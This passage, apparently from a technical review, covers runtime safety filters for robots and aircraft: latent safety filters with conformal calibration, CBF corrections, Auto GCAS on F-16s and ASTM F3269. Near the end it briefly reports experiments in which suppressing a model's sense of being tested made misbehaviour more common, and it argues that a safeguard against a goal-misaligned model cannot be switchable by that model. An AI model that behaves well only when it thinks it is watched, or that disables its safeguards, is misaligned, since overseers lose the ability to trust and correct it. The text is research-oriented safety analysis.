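The encoder can discard information about a hazard even when the camera shows it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter on the world model's latent state classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

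They set the filters' thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns held-out examples into an error bound. Each filter gives every action a danger score and refuses those at or above the threshold. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian took 598 dangerous actions that the filters had not trained on and put the threshold at the 11th lowest of their scores. A new dangerous action drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below it. This holds for any filter, even a bad one, but a bad filter pays for it by refusing more safe actions:

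| Filter's latent state | Dangerous actions accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| From a separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The average in the first row is also misleading. The filter met its 2% target because most hazards were walls, but it missed about one in seven of the hazards that the block caused. The bound also covers only random pushes like those in the data. A planner proposes different pushes, so the bound doesn't yet cover an arbitrary primary controller, and Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave that case to future work. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) instead calibrate bounds on the world model's errors and give them to a planner that keeps a safe distance from its constraints.

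### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome for a situation that was not in its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulation in which a car had to avoid a region missing from the training data. The world model predicted that if the car drove into the region, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on such predictions will let the robot drive into the hazard.

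Their method, UNISafe, adds several networks that each predict the next latent state. If they disagree by more than a threshold $\epsilon$, the filter treats the situation as a failure. With $u$ as the disagreement and $\kappa$ as a positive constant, the new margin is

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

The filter then computes $V$ from this margin, so the safety policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

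Seo and colleagues calibrate $\epsilon$ on familiar data because they have no examples of unseen hazards. Suppose they hold out 99 ordinary runs. For each run, they find the level of disagreement that, say, 90% of its steps stay below, and they set $\epsilon$ to the 95th lowest of these 99 levels. By conformal prediction, a new run of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of keeping 90% of its steps below $\epsilon$. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch, because the networks might all make the same wrong prediction.

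Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded safely | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 37.7% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the original filter, but overrode the policy five times as often. A cruder measure of disagreement, which also counts ordinary randomness as a lack of knowledge, reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished. On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 runs that had toppled a Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

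Networks trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that suddenly moved 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch. UNISafe's networks still agreed, and the car crashed. In a simulated task with an arm, UNISafe instead classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's error directly, by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. It uses the lowest $V$ within a certain distance of the prediction, and this distance grows after large errors. Cao and Bansal tested it in 480 runs on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing runs as theirs. However, their filter can't adapt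 until the world model has made an error, and they offer no formal safety guarantee.

### Changing the rule with a picture

The Skittles filter enforces only one rule, and a new rule would require a new classifier and a new $V$. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, lets the user specify at runtime what to avoid by supplying an image of it. For a robot that sweeps chocolates across a table, the image could show chocolates in the area that should stay empty.

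The filter measures how similar the current latent state is to that of the supplied image. Raw latent states worked poorly for this, so Agrawal and colleagues train a small network to convert them into a form in which similarity reflects, for example, how far apart the chocolates are. They train $V$ with random images from the world model's data as forbidden outcomes, so one filter learns to avoid many different outcomes.

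They set the similarity threshold by conformal prediction, using pairs of images that a user would consider the same failure. With an error level of 10%, the filter recognizes at least 90% of such pairs on average. This bounds missed failures, whereas UNISafe's calibration bounds false alarms. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, so $V$ may still contain errors.

In a car simulation with 50 different forbidden places, AnySafe's safety policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of starting states. A filter trained for a single place achieved 90.8% there, so AnySafe sacrificed little safety by handling many places. On the real sweeping robot, Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three fixed filters for three areas of the table. When they supplied an image of an area between two of these, only AnySafe recognized the danger. The method is only meant for images like those in the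 world model's training data, so a user can't forbid something absent from that data.

### From stopping the robot to correcting it

The filters described so far switch to the safety policy when danger is near, which often prevents the robot from finishing its task. A CBF filter instead makes the smallest correction that keeps $V$ from falling too fast. An exact reachability value can serve as a CBF, but in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found two reasons why the learned value didn't work as one.

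The first is that the margin function is a classifier, which learns to give nearly every safe state the same high score. $V$ is therefore also nearly flat across safe states. A gentle pull and a sharp one might both score 0.98 until just before the spill, when the value drops suddenly. The filter then has no basis for choosing the gentle pull while there is still time to prevent the spill.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues relate the steepest slope of $V$, written $L_V$, to that of the margin function, $L_\ell$:

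$$L_V\le L_\ell\cdot\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda L_f}\Big\}$$

$L_f$ is the largest factor by which one time step can stretch the difference between two states. Training weights each step $\lambda$ times as much as the one before, and the theorem needs $\lambda L_f<1$. With $\lambda=0.9$ and $L_f=1.05$, the value $V$ can be at most about 1.8 times as steep as the margin. A smooth margin therefore ensures a smooth value. The theorem doesn't prove that a steep margin must give a steep value, but the paper's plots for the simulated car show this happening.

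The other problem comes from the training data. Reinforcement learning estimates $V$ mostly from the safety policy's own actions, and that policy may never grasp the bag. The estimates are then poor for actions close to those of the task policy, which a CBF filter has to evaluate.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues address each problem separately. When training the margin function, they penalize slopes that differ from a fixed target along lines between safe and failed examples. This needs no new labels, and in the car simulation it reduced the largest jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. They also take half of the training data for $V$ from the task policy. At runtime, the filter scores up to 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds and, of those that satisfy the CBF condition, picks the one closest to the task policy's choice.

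They tested the result on the Skittles task, with 60 runs for each filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF with a classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF with a smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only the last one helped the robot finish more often. It frequently steered the gripper to a better grasp instead of stopping the lift. The mixed data also mattered, since a version without data from the task policy spilled sweets in 20% of trials in a separate test with a scripted unsafe lift.

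The simulation results are less impressive than the headline figure suggests. With a smooth margin, the CBF filter's corrections averaged 1.1, which is 45% smaller than the switching filter's average of 2.0. But the smooth margin had raised the switching filter's average from 1.5, its value with the classifier margin. The smooth margin lowered the CBF filter's own average from 1.3 to 1.1, or by about 15%.

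The repair also makes the filter somewhat less independent of the primary controller. The original filter protected two different policies and a person without retraining. A filter whose value function was trained on one policy's actions may evaluate another policy's actions less accurately.

### Reading the target from one attention head

AEGIS, the collision filter for vision-language-action models (VLAs), identifies the obstacle only at the start of a task, because its vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets similar information from the VLA itself. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that determines how much each position draws on every other. In the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, head 3 of layer 12 draws mostly on the part of the image showing the object the robot is about to approach.

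The KNOWS filter adds up this head's attention on each object over the last few steps and divides it by the object's area in the image. If a mug receives 6 units over 20 image patches and a box receives 9 over 90, the mug scores 0.3 and the box 0.1. KNOWS then treats the mug as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object scores clearly higher than the others, it treats them all as obstacles. A CBF filter then corrects the hand's motion, while a separate vision network tracks the objects' positions. Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond, and the whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

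Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to the SafeLIBERO benchmark and compared KNOWS with a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position from the simulator only at the start. A safe success in the table is a task completed without a collision, and the averages cover all four task groups.

| Obstacles and tasks (figures in %) | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, set once | Collisions, KNOWS | Safe successes, set once | Safe successes, KNOWS |
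|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, average | 82.3 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| Static and in the path, long tasks | 83.5 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 42.5 | 24.0 |
| Moving, average | 76.3 | 70.8 | 26.9 | 25.5 | 55.8 |
| Moving, goal tasks | 90.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 | 9.5 | 63.5 |

When obstacles moved, KNOWS prevented most collisions, while the filter that was set only once was nearly useless. This mainly shows that a filter should track obstacles as they move. The experiment lacks a fairer baseline that, like KNOWS, updates obstacle positions at every step but identifies the target without the attention head, so it is unclear how much the head contributes.

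On static long tasks, KNOWS had almost three times as many collisions as its competitor when the obstacle stood in the path. Some of the difference may come from the competitor's use of exact positions. The head could also be less reliable on these tasks, since Park and colleagues chose it based on four runs of a different task group. If the head points to the wrong object, KNOWS stops protecting that object.

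Park and colleagues call their collision condition a practical margin rather than a formal certificate. But the condition requires a gap between the hand's ellipsoid and the obstacle's along some direction, which is enough to show that the two don't overlap. The weaker points are that the shapes and positions are estimated, the filter predicts the next step with a linear approximation, and KNOWS doesn't protect the rest of the arm.

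KNOWS and the latent safety filters override the action, so the correction takes effect whatever the policy has computed. The Skittles filter judges danger with its own world model, so an error in the policy doesn't affect what that model predicts for a given action. But KNOWS relies on the network it is supposed to guard to judge danger. If the VLA misinterprets "pick up the mug" and reaches for a knife, the attention head will probably point to the knife, and KNOWS will remove it from the list of obstacles. AEGIS might still treat the knife as an obstacle, because a separate model selects what to avoid. Retraining the VLA could also move the signal to another head, so engineers would have to look for it again after every update.

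## What deployed systems show

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used output override on F-16 fighters to keep them from hitting the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then an autopilot takes over and pulls the aircraft up. In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is the primary controller and the autopilot is the backup.

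Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting "two recover" over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS took over. It levelled the wings and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in a little over three seconds at the dive's average speed.

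Accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

### How Auto GCAS decides to take over

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a NASA briefing on the flight tests, describes a calculation that requires no extra sensors on the aircraft, because the computer combines the aircraft's navigation data with a stored map of ground heights.

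1. **Scan the terrain.** The computer collects the heights of the ground in an area around the aircraft's path and keeps only the highest point at each distance. The result is a side view of the terrain.
2. **Predict a recovery.** It simulates what would happen if the autopilot took over now. After a short delay, the aircraft would roll until its wings were level, pull up at 5 g and climb away. The simulation takes the aircraft's mass, load and available thrust into account.
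3. **Compare the two.** If the predicted path comes too close to the terrain, after an allowance for errors, the autopilot takes over and carries out the recovery.
4. **Return control.** Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot flies again.

This is the Simplex logic, with a simulated backup instead of a precomputed safe set. Keeping only the highest point makes the comparison fast and conservative. If the ground three miles away is 2,000 feet high straight ahead and 3,500 feet high at the edge of the scanned area, the computer treats all the ground at that distance as 3,500 feet high.

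The test crews flew towards real mountains, and engineers simulated every run first. In the early runs, the recovery started at least four seconds before the last moment at which it would have worked. For selected runs, the engineers then reduced this margin to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, but stopped reducing it if the crew became uncomfortable. In an earlier programme, a research F-16 had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight, with more than 40 evaluation pilots.

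### Keeping false alarms away from pilots

Before Auto GCAS, engineers put six warning systems on the F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and conscious pilots ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early.

The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their aims: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. This order means accepting that the system will fail to prevent some crashes. By contrast, most of the language-model experiments in earlier sections were designed to stop as many attacks as possible, and measured refusals of harmless requests as a side effect.

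The developers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). The nuisance budget is the time between the earliest takeover that pilots would accept and the last one that would still clear the ground.

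Measuring this budget in seconds was new, because earlier systems had used height above the ground. An aircraft 1,000 feet above the point where it must begin to recover has ten seconds left if it is descending at 100 feet per second, and a takeover then would annoy the pilot. At 500 feet per second, it has only two seconds left. A fixed height limit would either interrupt the pilot during the slow descent or react dangerously late during the fast one.

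The budget also limits how much error the system can allow for. If pilots accept a takeover two seconds before the last possible moment, the allowances for errors in the map, the navigation and the autopilot must fit within those two seconds. If those allowances add up to three seconds, the designers must either annoy pilots with earlier takeovers or accept some risk of hitting the ground. A strong recovery manoeuvre helps, because an aircraft that can pull 5 g can wait longer than one limited to 2 g.

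Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's avoidance of false alarms did the most to earn their trust. The pilots also valued two arrows on the cockpit display that move towards each other as a takeover approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much might use those arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. Pilots can also turn the system off, so even a perfect algorithm would not protect those who found it annoying enough to disable.

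These results come from test pilots, and everyday service is harder to judge. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) say that some nuisance takeovers are expected in military flying, but they give no rate.

### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014 on its page *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, according to *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a NEWSru.co.il report that Israel will install the system on its F-16s. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the developer, the Air Force Research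 Laboratory, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The two pages' figures may differ simply because the pages date from different times.

The saves happened in real emergencies, on a fleet of more than 600 US Air Force F-16s, according to Lockheed Martin. Simulations cannot fully reproduce a steep dive with an unconscious pilot and the usual errors in sensors and maps. The record is also good evidence that pilots will leave such a system on, whereas they switched off some of the earlier warnings.

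The published counts of Auto GCAS successes are limited evidence of how often the system works. Lyons and colleagues write that the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before. If Auto GCAS had faced exactly 12 emergencies and succeeded in all of them, that would show with 95% confidence only that its success rate is above about 78%. Showing that the rate is above 98% would take 149 successes without a failure. The counts also include only successes, so they can't be used to work out how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway or how many takeovers were unnecessary.

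Nobody can be sure what would have happened without the system. In two saves in Nevada, the software took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the system had saved both pilots, but that both had regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. Perhaps one of them would have woken in time without it. That seems unlikely to explain all 12 saves, but an exact count of lives saved is always partly a judgement.

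LeClair and colleagues say that Auto GCAS significantly reduced ground collisions on fighters after manual warning systems had failed to. They compare accidents over time, without a randomly chosen group of aircraft without the system, so changes in training or missions may also have contributed. The earlier systems still provide a useful contrast because they addressed the same hazard on the same aircraft.

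Military users evidently find Auto GCAS's record convincing. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system was introduced on the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that two more types of aircraft will get it.

### Flying an uncertified function behind a trusted monitor

ASTM International, a standards organization, has turned the same idea into a general method for aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aviation safety process, such as a neural network or a part made for cars. Auto GCAS is one of its worked examples, with the pilot as the complex function.

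F3269 was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It requires four components around the complex function:

| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check the data, including whether independent measurements are consistent with each other |
| Safety monitor | Detect behaviour that will lead out of the safe state, and choose which function is in control |
| Switch | Pass on the output of the chosen function and no other |
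| Recovery function | Keep the aircraft within its bounds, using only data that the input manager has checked |

Designers have to develop these four components to an assured standard, which is stricter the more dangerous a failure of the complex function would be. The complex function doesn't have to meet that standard. A manufacturer can therefore replace a neural network after certification with few changes to the approval, as long as the components around it still work as required. ASTM adds that designers should not use this as an excuse for a poor complex function.

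F3269 also requires designers to calculate where the protection works. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the conditions in which monitor $j$ can reliably detect trouble, and $D_{R_i}$ those in which recovery function $i$ can reliably deal with it. The coverage is

$$D=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{R_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

so at least one monitor and at least one recovery function must work. For example, if the recovery works between 100 and 300 knots and the monitor between 50 and 250, the aircraft is covered between 100 and 250. A second monitor that works from 240 to 320 knots would extend the coverage to 300. The designer must make sure that the system operates only within this range.

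F3269 also requires the designer to add up every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and to prevent a dangerous jolt when control switches, since details like these can make a sound design fail. It only recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and lets the designer choose the number, which seems too lenient given what happened with the F-16's warning systems.

Following F3269 doesn't automatically get an aircraft approved. ASTM noted in 2021 that regulators had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such functions. LeClair and colleagues propose a certification route for small private aeroplanes, based on tests of NASA software designed around F3269. In 53 flights, the system avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and made few unnecessary takeovers. The tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software.

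The flights totaled 61.3 hours. A fault that never occurred in that time could still occur as often as once in 20 hours. Hobbs and colleagues put the limit for the worst failures in commercial aviation at about one in a billion flight hours. Flight tests alone can't show that a system meets that limit, which is why F3269 relies so heavily on assuring the monitor and the recovery function beforehand.

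### Keeping a factory robot away from people

Industrial robots use a similar override called speed-and-separation monitoring, which the current ISO 10218 standard covers. A scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the safety controller slows or stops the arm before the gap becomes too small.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react and the arm another 0.3 seconds to stop at a steady rate. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. The stop must therefore begin at a distance of at least

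$$0.64+0.10+0.15=0.89\text{ m}$$

plus a margin for measurement errors and for an outstretched arm that the scanner might miss. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the limit is 1.09 metres.

Like other overrides, keeping a robot arm at a distance from people works the same way whether or not a neural network moves the arm. But distance doesn't protect a person from a sharp tool the robot throws or a part it assembles wrongly.

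### Steering in tests and in products

The evidence for activation steering in earlier sections came from test prompts, simulators and laboratory robots. Those experiments can measure how often a known attack works, but they can't provide the years of exposure to unplanned situations that the F-16 fleet has had.

AI companies also use steering as a testing tool. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, to find out whether it behaved well only because it recognized the test. Some of the edits made misbehaviour more common. Such experiments help a company decide whether to release a model, but they do not protect users after release.

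Steering has also reached the public at least once. For a day in May 2024, Anthropic let people talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot in which researchers had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The chatbot brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything, which illustrated how a strong edit can spill over into unrelated answers. Anthropic released it to demonstrate interpretability research, not as a safeguard, but it showed that a company can run an edited model on live traffic.

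The probes that Google has put into Gemini and the one that Anthropic tried on production traffic read hidden states without changing them, so their results provide little evidence about how steering would perform in service. Public documents may not show every system in use, because a company could steer a live model without announcing it. To build a record like Auto GCAS's, a company would have to publish how often steering was active, how often it changed a harmless answer and how many harmful answers still got through.

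### Why a chatbot is harder to protect than an F-16

The 12-year service record of Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, is relevant to its future performance because the ground and the laws of flight stay the same. But attackers adapt to a chatbot's safeguard, so its success rate last year may not predict its success rate next year.

Auto GCAS also has a precise definition of its hazard. Pilots' comfort limits gave the designers a boundary in seconds between a useful takeover and a nuisance, and this boundary was similar enough across aircraft that a single equation could approximate it. The danger of a chemistry answer, by contrast, depends on who asks and what they already know, and reviewers may disagree about the same answer.

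Leveling the wings and pulling up also works in almost every emergency that Auto GCAS handles. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is a refusal, which would be a poor response to someone who urgently needs medical advice. An AI agent that has moved half a company's files to a new server may do more damage by stopping than by continuing.

The pilot also wants the system to work. Auto GCAS lets the pilot override it or switch it off, which is reasonable because the pilot is trained and can see the situation. A safeguard against a model that might be pursuing the wrong goal can't give the model that option.

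Engineers can meet F3269's coverage rule for an aircraft by writing down ranges of speed, height and attitude, then showing where the monitor and the recovery work. Nobody can list a chatbot's possible conversations in this way, and a learned classifier for harmful text would itself count as a complex function unless someone found a way to assure it. The evidence from aircraft applies best to narrow rules about an agent's actions, such as a limit on payments, where a program can check the condition exactly and blocking the action is safe.
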